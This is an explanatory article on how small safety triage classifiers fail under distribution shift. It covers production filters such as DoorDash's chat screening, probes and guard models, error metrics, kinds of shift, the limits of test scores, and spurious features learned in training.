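# Distribution shift and out-of-distribution failure in small text classifiers used for safety triage

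## What a safety triage classifier does

A safety triage classifier is a small machine-learning model that makes the first decision about a piece of text: pass it, block it, or refer it to a stronger model or a person. Operators of chat services, forums and AI assistants use these classifiers because they receive more messages than staff could read, and checking every message with a large language model would be too slow and expensive. "Small" here means cheap enough to run on every message.

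These classifiers learn from a fixed set of labelled text and often misclassify text that differs from it in wording, source, format or intent. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and call text from outside the training data's source out-of-distribution (OOD). Failures at this first stage are hard to repair because a harmful message that the classifier passes is usually not checked again.

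### DoorDash's chat filter

The food delivery company DoorDash screens messages between customers and couriers before they arrive. *SafeChat*, a 2026 conference talk by Pereira, put the volume at over four million messages a day. A call to a large language model took two to ten seconds, which is too slow for chat, and four million calls a day would have cost too much. The team first ran the chat through a free moderation service and found that only a small single-digit percentage of messages was unsafe, so a cheap filter for the obvious cases could handle most of the screening.

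Pereira (2025) describes the origin of that filter in *SafeChat*, an earlier post on the company's engineering blog. In the first version, the free service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model checked the rest, and a slower, more precise one checked any that still looked suspicious. After some months, this system had produced about 10 million data points. DoorDash used them to train its own small classifier, which replaced the first two layers.

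The classifier gives each message a safe score and an unsafe score that add up to 1. If the unsafe score is above 0.5, the message goes to the precise language model, which rates it from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. Pereira compares the classifier to an airport metal detector, whose alarm means only that somebody should take a closer look. The system's response depends on the severity. It censors a swear word, blocks an insult, and for a threat also offers the recipient a free cancellation. Human safety agents review severe or repeated offences.

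The blog post reports that the small classifier handles 99.8% of messages without escalating them, while the talk reports only that fewer than 10% are escalated. Both report that safety incidents fell by about half, but this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Neither gives the share of harmful messages that the classifier misses.

AI companies use the same layout. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content touching on biology or self-harm, which a larger reasoning model then reviews. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute, which suggests why OpenAI does not run the larger model on everything.

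### Four kinds of small classifier

The simplest kind counts the words and two-word phrases in a message, multiplies each count by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The steps after counting are called logistic regression. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a model of this kind to detect prompt injection, which is text meant to override an AI system's instructions. A common variant replaces the counts with an embedding, a list of numbers that a small language model computes to represent the meaning of the text. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the embedding took about 35 milliseconds per request and the logistic regression added less than 3.

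Fine-tuned encoders are the next step up and, unlike word counts, take word order and context into account. An encoder is a language model that turns a whole text into a numerical representation without generating text. Encoders such as DistilBERT and DeBERTa typically have from under 100 million to about 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Developers take an encoder that has already learned general English and train it further on labelled messages.

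A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a larger language model, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. The model computes these anyway, so the probe itself is the only extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report probes that matched or beat language-model classifiers on cyberattack prompts at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since put probes of this kind into Gemini. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving at a factor of about a million with Llama-3.3-70B as the larger model. A recent probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) has about 350,000 parameters. Only someone who runs the larger model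 can read its activations, so a company that rents its AI from somebody else cannot use a probe.

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The small ones have between half a billion and about eight billion parameters. Live chat has long relied on fixed classifiers because models that write out an answer take seconds per check (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*). Newer guard models avoid this delay by returning a score directly. PolicyLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, scores a message for several categories in one pass. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that guard models that classify directly took about 29 milliseconds per input at one billion parameters, 50 at three billion and 68 at eight billion.

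People use these models mainly because they are fast and cheap to run, but they can also be more accurate. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform the company's much larger reasoning model working directly from a written policy.

### From labelled examples to a decision

A safety triage classifier is trained on messages labeled 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The labels may come from paid annotators, complaints or another model, and their source affects how the classifier scores messages. DoorDash's first harmful examples came from complaints, and people complain only about fairly bad messages. The resulting classifier gave almost everything a score near 0 or 1, and Pereira's team had to add milder cases, graded by the moderation service, to get useful scores in between.

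The model gives each message a score p between 0 and 1, and a loss function measures how far the score is from the label. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, which is −log p for a harmful message and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A harmful message with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and one with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss. A conventional classifier never receives the written policy that the annotators followed. According to OpenAI, it has to infer the policy from what the harmful examples have in common and how they differ from the harmless ones.

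A guard model needs one more step, because a language model's natural output is a word. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a guard model of three billion parameters trained on about 54 million examples, turns moderation into a yes/no question. The model computes a raw value z for each of the two possible answers, and the score is

exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

A threshold then converts the score into a decision. Shieldstral flags anything above 0.5. Shire and Kim instead held back part of their data as a validation set, tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002, and kept the one with the best balance of errors. Five training runs of the same DeBERTa model that differed only in random seed produced thresholds between 0.01 and 0.904. A score of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning across models, or even across training runs of the same model.

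Developers publish a test score measured on a third portion of the data, which they keep out of both training and the choice of threshold. Using this score to predict performance in use assumes that future messages will come from the same distribution as the training text, an imagined source from which each example is an independent random draw. If they do, the error rate on the test portion is an unbiased estimate of the error rate in use, and a larger test set makes the estimate more precise. With 3,918 test messages, the number Shire and Kim used, the margin of error would be at most about 1.6 percentage points either way. If the messages come from a different distribution, the test score does not guarantee any particular error rate in use, however large the test set.

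DoorDash's classifier cleared abusive messages that used abbreviations as obviously safe, so the language model behind it, which might have interpreted them correctly, never received them. The team usually learns of such gaps when a complaint reaches a human agent. In this case, it collected abusive messages with abbreviations and retrained the classifier.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose a test set holds 200 harmful and 800 harmless messages, and a classifier flags 150 of the harmful ones and 40 of the harmless ones.

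- Recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags: 150 of 200, or 75%. The other 50 are misses.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags: 40 of 800, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful: 150 of 190, or 79%. Unlike the other two, it depends on the mix of messages, and it falls as harmful ones become rarer.

Many papers combine precision and recall into a single number, F1, their harmonic mean (0.77 in this example).

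Each of these figures is measured at a single threshold, and lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful message scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. But AUC gives equal weight to operating ranges that nobody would use, which can hide differences that matter. On test data from the training distribution, Shire and Kim's word-count model had an AUC of 0.994 and their DeBERTa model 0.998, but at a threshold of 0.5 the word-count model flagged 5.1% of harmless prompts and DeBERTa 1.2%.

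For this reason, safety results are often reported as recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The operator decides how many false alarms to tolerate, sets the threshold to match, and measures how much of the harmful text the classifier still catches. On a service with four million messages a day, almost all of them harmless, each percentage point of false positives adds nearly 40,000 false alarms daily. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of benign validation transcripts.

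The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what happens when a conversation is flagged. At a rate of 1%, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained detected 43% of high-stakes conversations (those that might lead to significant harm), and the best language model detected 55%. They considered the probes and most of the language models too weak to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. As a first filter, the same probes could run at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, with much higher recall, because a false alarm would then only require some extra computing.

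### How far guard models differ on the same data

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on the same 79,331 texts, of which 43,393 were harmful. Recall ranged from 15.8% to 84.0%, and model size explained almost none of the variation. The table shows nine of the models, with false-positive rates calculated from the published recall, precision and class sizes.

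| Model | Parameters | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84% | 46% | 69% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77% | 31% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74% | 33% | 73% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 69% | 25% | 77% |
| PoliteGuard | 110 million | 59% | 54% | 57% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45% | 12% | 82% |
| Llama Guard | 12 billion | 33% | 11% | 79% |
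| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20 billion | 25% | 7% | 81% |
| MetaHateBERT | 110 million | 16% | 10% | 65% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. Ranking by recall is a doubtful way to choose a model. Qwen Guard comes first even though it flags nearly half of the harmless texts. PoliteGuard, which was built to classify text by politeness, ranks above ShieldGemma even though it barely distinguishes harmful from harmless text.

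Qwen Guard and GPT-OSS Safeguard can be compared more fairly at the same false-positive rate. Qwen Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the ranking counts as harmful. Counting it as safe instead lowers Qwen Guard's recall to 47% and its false-positive rate to about 7%, the same as that of GPT-OSS Safeguard, whose recall is 25%. Qwen Guard is still the better detector on these data, but its recall is about twice that of GPT-OSS Safeguard, rather than more than three times as high, as in the ranking.

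The labels are a weak point. About 85% of the texts, including every harmless one, come from one collection, RealToxicityPrompts, and were labelled by applying a 0.5 cutoff to scores from an automatic toxicity rater. Some of the apparent errors must be disagreements with that rater over borderline text, and the false-positive rates are probably the least reliable figures in the table. The gap between models remains on human-labelled texts, where Qwen Guard caught 95% of 11,553 harmful texts, GPT-OSS Safeguard 36%, and MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech detector, 10%.

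Qwen Guard, the leading model, flagged all 103 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI systems, but only 84 of the 154 from StrongREJECT, a similar collection. Nemotron Safety and WildGuard flagged all 154.

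## Kinds of distribution shift and what each does to the error rates

Qwen Guard's recall is 100% on HarmBench but 55% on StrongREJECT, so recall depends on the source of the text as well as the classifier. If half of a service's harmful requests resembled HarmBench and half resembled StrongREJECT, Qwen Guard would catch about 77% of them, and that figure would change with the mix. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls such a change sub-population shift, in which the proportions change but each kind of message stays the same. Other shifts alter the messages themselves, the share that are harmful, or the rule for what counts as harmful.

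### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for the text of a message and y for its correct label, 1 or 0. The training distribution gives each pair a probability p(x, y), and the text met in use has its own distribution q(x, y). Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2011), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any difference between the two. The joint probability splits into factors in two ways:

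p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often a text occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given that text. The prevalence, p(y = 1), is the share of all messages that are harmful, and p(x|y) is how often a text occurs among harmful messages or among harmless ones. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these quantities changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. One example is the abusive abbreviations that DoorDash's classifier cleared. Couriers and moderators would have judged these messages the same way, but the training data contained few messages written like them. A classifier that had learned p(y|x) correctly for every text would handle the new messages as well as possible. Real classifiers learn it only roughly, and mainly for text like their training data, so recall and the false-positive rate can each rise or fall.

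In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on a set in which 45% of the messages are harmful and deploys it where 3% are. Harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before. The change in p(y) also changes p(y|x). By Bayes' rule, a text that was as likely to be harmful as harmless in the training set has about a 4% chance of being harmful in deployment.

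In concept shift, the relation between text and label, p(y|x), changes, even if the same texts arrive as often as before. This happens when drug sellers adopt an innocent word as a code name, or when an operator changes its safety policy. The classifier still gives every message the same score as before, so some decisions that used to be right become errors. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any learning method, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs.

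Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that researchers used the same name for different kinds of shift, and that one paper gave two non-equivalent definitions of covariate shift. Several factors can also change at once, a problem they considered too hard to solve at the time.

The kind of shift determines the repair. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on classifiers that sort requests to a virtual assistant and abstain when they cannot certify that their answers are precise enough. In one test, out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total. When the experimenters knew the new proportions exactly and resampled the old labelled data to match, the system answered 46% of requests, with 93.5% precision. When the system had to estimate the proportions, it answered 69%, but precision fell to 86.7%.

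The experimenters also simulated a change in the relation between input and outcome by turning some confident correct answers into errors. At 5% severity, new labels from the changed traffic restored precision to 91.3%, and the system answered 52% of requests. At 10%, the system could not certify its answers in any run.

### Precision when harmful messages are rare

Label shift does not change recall or the false-positive rate. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove this in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. A classifier's decision depends on the label only through the text, so if harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before, the same share of each will score above the threshold.

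Precision does change. With π for the prevalence, it is

precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false-positive rate).

The table shows the results for a million messages at two levels of prevalence, using a hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It also shows the results after a further shift raises the classifier's false-positive rate to 5%.

| | 10% harmful | 0.1% harmful | 0.1% harmful, false-positive rate 5% |
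|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 90,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,000 | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Total flagged | 99,000 | 10,890 | 50,850 |
| Precision | 91% | 8% | 2% |

When prevalence is 0.1%, reviewers who check everything the classifier flags read about 12 messages for each harmful one. After the rise in false positives, they read about 56, and the queue is nearly five times as long but contains no more harmful messages. If the operator has staff for only the original 10,890 reviews and they take messages from the queue at random, they will reach about 193 of the 900 harmful messages in it. The classifier's recall is still 90%, but the system now finds 19% of all harmful messages.

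Raising the threshold would shorten the queue but increase misses. To reach even 50% precision at this prevalence while keeping 90% recall, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of 0.09%. An ordinary test set can hardly confirm that rate, because 800 harmless messages would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

Testing a classifier on mostly harmful data reveals little about its precision when harmful inputs are rare. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect in financial data, where official calendars showed which detected events were real. They ran one detector on three pools of candidates. Its precision was 100% where every candidate was a real event, 91% where 82% were, and 18% where about 10% were. Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5% for the third pool, while the precision formula, using that pool's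 own prevalence and recall, gave 17.7%. When every candidate is real, even a detector that accepts everything has perfect precision, so the 100% result gives no information about the false-positive rate.

Safety benchmarks can have the same flaw. Gadzi Język, a Polish collection of 520 toxic prompts, consists almost entirely of prompts about crime. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) reports that a classifier that labels every input as crime would score an F1 of 0.91 on the paper's test portion of the collection. When the researchers used the collection to choose thresholds for their own classifier, the classifier flagged every safe input as crime. Refitting the thresholds on a mixture that included safe text fixed this but lowered recall on the toxic prompts.

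*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski et al., 2026) compares several guard models on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users. The paper's own encoder, with 124 million parameters, flagged about 85 prompts, of which 66 were harmful, a precision of 78%. Qwen3Guard, with 600 million parameters, flagged about 581, of which about 66 were harmful, a precision of 11%. Both models were run on the same prompts, so low prevalence alone cannot explain the difference. Qwen3Guard raised more false alarms, and because harmful prompts were rare, these made up most of its flags. The annotators judged each model by its own definition of harm, so the two sets of harmful prompts need not be the same. They also read only prompts that at least one model had flagged, so recall is unknown.

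If the shift is purely one of prevalence, an operator can estimate the new prevalence without labelling anything. Lipton and colleagues' method works backwards from the share of messages that the classifier flags. With two classes, it reduces to

π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

The correction formula is reliable only if nothing except prevalence has changed. In the middle column of the table, the classifier flags 1.089% of messages, and the formula correctly gives a prevalence of 0.1%. In the last column, the classifier flags 5.085%. An operator who still assumed a 1% false-positive rate would calculate a prevalence of 4.6%, about 46 times the true figure, and would mistake the classifier's failure for a surge in abuse.

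### Background shift and semantic shift

Shifts in text also differ in which part of the message changes. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into background features, whose distribution is the same for every label, and semantic features, whose distribution depends on the label. In film reviews, "movie" is background and "beautifully" is semantic. They call a move from film reviews to book reviews a background shift, because it replaces "movie" with "book" but keeps most words of praise. Semantic shift occurs when new classes appear, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

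Background shift occurs when the owner of a filter for delivery chat applies it to a cooking forum, where people use much the same insults but discuss different topics. Semantic shift occurs when users begin to send instructions for self-harm and the only harmful messages in the training data were insults and threats. The filter has only two labels, so it must classify the new kind of message as harmful or harmless without having been trained on any examples of it. The two shifts often occur together, and Arora and colleagues classify each case by whichever dominates.

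Background shift can be almost harmless or lower accuracy considerably, so knowing that the topic or style has changed is not enough to predict the damage. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder to tell positive from negative film reviews, and its accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. When they trained on Yelp and tested on the film reviews, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points. On a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, one model's accuracy fell by 22.6 points when the dataset changed, though the label scheme also differed slightly. The definition of background shift also assumes that background features carry no information about the label, but in real training sets they often do.

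### Rare, ambiguous and evasive messages

Whether a message is out-of-distribution depends on its source, and an odd-looking message may well belong to the training distribution. If one in 10,000 messages from the training source describes poisoning a pet, such messages are rare but in-distribution. The test score is still an unbiased estimate of the average error, rare messages included, but it provides almost no information about the error rate on these messages. A test set of 3,918 messages, like Shire and Kim's, has about a two in three chance of containing none of them. Collecting more data from the same source would eventually supply some, but it would not represent a source that the developer had left out.

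An ambiguous message is one that informed people disagree about, and it can be typical of the training data. Wróbel and colleagues collected seven or eight ratings for each text and trained their classifier on the share of annotators who chose each category. They treat texts on which 40% to 60% of annotators agree as truly ambiguous. For these texts, a score near 0.5 is the correct output, and more data will not resolve the disagreement. An out-of-distribution message, by contrast, may be clear to a human reader.

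Someone trying to evade the filter chooses text because the classifier gets it wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data, so we can't use an average error rate to predict how often the classifier will fail on that text.

### "I'm going to kill him" in a game and on a helpline

"I'm going to kill him" is common in gaming chat, where it usually refers to a character on the screen, but on a helpline for victims of domestic abuse it may be a real threat. Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023), in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, warn that their classifier for game chat may label a phrase neutral even though it would be a threat in everyday language. That label is correct in game chat.

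Suppose that 0.1% of gaming messages are real threats, and that this sentence appears in one in 50 real threats and one in 1,000 harmless messages. A gaming message containing the sentence then has about a 2% chance of being a real threat. If real threats made up 1% of messages, as they might on the helpline, and nothing else changed, the shift would be pure label shift and the chance would rise to 17%. But helpline callers have no game to talk about, so perhaps only one harmless message in 100,000 contains the sentence, which would raise the chance to 95%. With these invented numbers, most of the difference between the two services comes from the harmless use becoming rarer, which a correction for prevalence would miss.

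For a classifier that reads only the sentence, this is a concept shift, because the text is identical but p(y|x) has gone from 2% to 95%. The sentence was also common in the training data, so its wording gives no sign that anything has changed. If the input included the name of the service, the same labeling rule could hold in both places, and the move to the helpline would be a covariate shift. The classifier would still need examples from the helpline to learn that rule. Whether a change is a concept shift therefore depends partly on how much of the situation the developer includes in x.

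The same is true within a single service. *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Multiplayer Games* (2025) describes abuse spread over several messages, none toxic alone, so neither an annotator nor a classifier can detect it from one message. When Yang and colleagues gave their classifier the earlier lines of chat, its F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.82.

The two operators may also need to detect different things. A game company needs to know whether one player is abusing another, while a helpline needs to know whether anybody is in danger, and would send the message to a counsellor instead of blocking it. Even a classifier given the whole conversation would then need new labels.

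### An upper limit on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the distribution met in use the target, T. For a classifier h from a family H, such as all logistic regressions on word counts, the limit is

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

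The error is the share of all messages that h gets wrong. The divergence term, ½ d(S, T), measures how differently the classifiers in H behave on the two distributions. Any two of them disagree on some share of source messages and some share of target messages. The term is the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target error rates of the best joint classifier, the member of H for which that sum is lowest.

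The proof compares h with this best joint classifier. h can be wrong on the target only where the joint classifier is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most the divergence term. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. With a source error of 2%, a divergence term of 30% and a λ of 5%, the target error can be at most 37%.

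An operator can estimate the source error from an ordinary labelled test set. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled messages from both distributions. The operator trains another classifier to tell source messages from target messages, and the more often it succeeds, the larger the divergence. This gives only a lower estimate, as Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a valid bound needs an upper one. Estimating λ requires labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues left λ out of their experiments on product reviews because they expected it to be negligible there, and remarked that anyone with enough target labels to measure it would not need to adapt a source classifier.

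The bound covers the worst case for the whole family, and a particular classifier may do far better. A word-count model could tell Arora and colleagues' film reviews from their Yelp reviews almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, so the divergence term would be close to 1 and the bound would allow nearly any error rate, yet accuracy went up. The sentence pairs on which accuracy fell by 22.6 points were equally easy to tell apart. The monitor in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) correctly detected a shift in 87% of its tests, but a detectable shift need not make moderation less safe, as *DriftGuard* (2026) points out.

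The divergence is still somewhat useful for comparing sources. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews of other products and tested them on clothing reviews, and the sources that diverged more from the clothing reviews gave higher errors. They cautioned against reading their calculated curves as estimates of the true error.

Concept shift exposes a more serious gap. If an operator changes its policy while users keep writing the same messages, the source error stays low and the divergence is zero. Only λ rises, and nobody can estimate it without new labels. "I'm going to kill him" also adds to λ for a classifier that sees only the text, because no single label is right for both services.

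Even a small bound on total error would give little assurance for safety triage, because it does not limit the share of harmful messages missed. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a classifier that passes everything has an error rate of 0.1% but misses every harmful message.

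## Spurious features and why training favours them

Training data usually contain several features that predict a label, and some of these are spurious, meaning that they predict the label in the training data but not in general. Suppose a delivery company collects its abusive examples from complaints, and most complaints concern late orders. The word "late" would then predict abuse in the company's training set but almost nothing on a cooking forum.

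### Spurious, causal and weak features

A causal feature is whatever makes the label correct. Deleting the threat from a threatening message may well make it harmless, but deleting "late" from an abusive message leaves it abusive.

A feature can also be weak but valid. People usually address a threat to somebody, so "you" is probably slightly more common in threats than in other messages on any service. The word doesn't make a message harmful and predicts little on its own, but a classifier can keep using it after a shift because the connection comes from the nature of threats. You therefore can't tell from how strongly a feature predicts the label in the training data whether it will still predict the label after a shift.

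*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) formally defines invariant features as those used by the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across all the distributions it might meet, and spurious features as all the others. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on where the classifier might run. "I'm going to kill him" could be a usable sign of danger if the classifier will run only on helplines, but spurious if it might also run in games.

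A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a trained classifier relies on it. To test for reliance, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model rewrite a text to remove a feature without changing the correct label. If the classifier's score for the label that the feature predicts then drops, the classifier was relying on the feature. They tested 13 word patterns that strongly predicted whether a film review was positive or negative. Removing a pattern while preserving the reviewer's opinion changed the score of BERT, an early and widely used encoder, by less than one percentage point on average. The patterns were ordinary words of praise and criticism, so this is the result one would hope for.

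### A trigger word that outweighs a threat

Suppose half of the training messages are harmful. A threat appears in 80% of the harmful messages and 20% of the harmless ones, since people also quote and report threats. A trigger word appears in 95% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones, because of how the developer collected the data. Within each class, the two cues occur independently.

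By Bayes' rule, each cue then shifts the log-odds that a message is harmful by a fixed amount. A threat adds ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and its absence subtracts the same amount. For the word, the amount is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. With enough data, logistic regression would learn these weights and give the following scores.

| Message contains | Log-odds | Score | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and word | 4.33 | 0.99 | Flag |
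| Word only | 1.56 | 0.83 | Flag |
| Threat only | −1.56 | 0.17 | Pass |
| Neither | −4.33 | 0.01 | Pass |

The classifier always follows the word, because 2.94 is larger than 1.39. It is right 95% of the time on the training distribution, and no classifier using only these two cues could do better. A test set from the same source would show the same accuracy.

Suppose the classifier moves to a service where the word appears in 10% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones. It flags 10% of each, so its recall falls from 95% to 10%. With balanced classes its accuracy is 50%, as it would be at any frequency that was the same in both classes. A classifier that used only the threat would still be right 80% of the time.

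The threat still affects the score, though not the decision. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.1, the classifier would flag any message with either cue. On the new service, that would give a recall of 82% and a false-positive rate of 28%. On the training data, the lower threshold raises recall from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 24%, so someone who had seen only that data would have no reason to expect such a gain on the new service.

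### Why training prefers such cues

In the toy case, the word is the better predictor, so any method that minimises the average loss will use it. Neural networks can also rely on a spurious feature that is no more predictive than the valid one if it is easier to learn, a tendency called simplicity bias. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated an image experiment by Shah and colleagues that isolates this effect. The top half of each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a car or a truck. In training, both halves predicted the label perfectly. On test pictures whose halves disagreed, the network classified by the digit every time and got 0% right. For a text classifier, a single word is similarly easier to learn than the meaning of a sentence.

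Nagarajan and colleagues asked why classifiers use spurious features even when the valid feature predicts every label, a straight boundary separates the classes, and the spurious feature is right only most of the time. They found two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew, and proved their results for linear classifiers.

Geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. Many sets of weights can separate the same training examples, and gradient descent, the usual training method, tends in the long run towards the smallest weights that do so with a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that these weights have to grow as the training set grows, probably because larger sets contain more difficult examples. A classifier that uses only the valid feature needs weights large enough for all the examples. A classifier that also gives some weight to the spurious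 feature can use it to separate the majority of examples, and needs only enough weight on the valid feature for the minority where the spurious feature is wrong. Because the minority is small, the second classifier has smaller weights overall.

Let r be the size of the weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w satisfies

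1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

When the minority is so small that r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Suppose the spurious feature helps the classifier get a training message right with a margin of exactly 1. If that feature changes sign, the margin falls by at least 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, to −0.2 or lower, and the classifier gets the message wrong. When r is 0.9, w is at most 0.11, so the same change lowers the margin by at most 0.22 and the classifier still gets the message right.

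Statistical skew arises because gradient descent takes very long to reach the smallest weights, which in the simplest version of the task ignore the spurious feature entirely. At the start of training, every example affects the weights about equally. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, its weight grows in proportion to p − (1 − p), or 0.9 when p is 95%. Once the classifier gets most examples right, the updates become tiny, and the spurious weight shrinks relative to the valid one only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the relative weight at step 1,000 would not halve until step 1,000,000.

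To separate the two effects in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built an image set in which the spurious feature was uninformative, then duplicated the images where it matched the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry, but the networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the spurious feature. This could matter for safety data, where one popular jailbreak template may appear hundreds of times with small changes. However, most of the experiments used images, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect real tasks to involve further causes.

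### Models with equal test scores

Sometimes the training data favour neither the spurious feature nor the real one. Suppose the trigger word appears in exactly those messages that contain a threat. A classifier that uses only the word and one that uses only the threat then make the same decision on every message, and both score 80% on a test set. On a service where the word is equally common in both classes, the classifier that uses the word drops to 50%, while the other still scores 80%.

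D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which of these models the developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. They trained copies of the same model with different seeds in computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In every field, copies with nearly equal test scores behaved differently in stress tests, which measure particular behaviours that the ordinary test score does not cover.

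A developer can use the same procedure to diagnose a failure. If all the copies fail in the same way, the training data probably favour the spurious feature, and the developer needs different data. If only some copies fail, the same data can produce a better model, and a stress test can identify it. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test: comparing accuracy across subgroups, measuring accuracy on deliberately shifted data, and changing one detail of a text to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

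The size of the problem varies. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets with realistic shifts. Excluding two datasets whose scores depend on small subgroups, they found that the standard deviation across repeated runs averaged 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 points on unshifted data. They suggest that chance may have had less effect because their training sets cover many sources.

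### Classifiers that saw half of each example

The best-known evidence of spurious features in text comes from natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. These labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. To build the datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

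Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-and-phrase classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached about 53%, compared with 35%. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires seeing both, so the classifier should have done no better than guessing.

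The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a premise, they often added "no", "never" or "nobody". To write something that must be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or dropped a number. To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause, which made neutral hypotheses longer. Even "cat" signalled contradiction, probably because many premises described photographs of dogs. Some habits may have come from the instructions, whose worked example changed "two dogs" in a field into "animals outdoors".

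Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap may overstate how much the model depended on these clues, because the remaining pairs may be harder for other reasons too, but a single score for the whole test set does not show the gap at all.

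Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a clue for them. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

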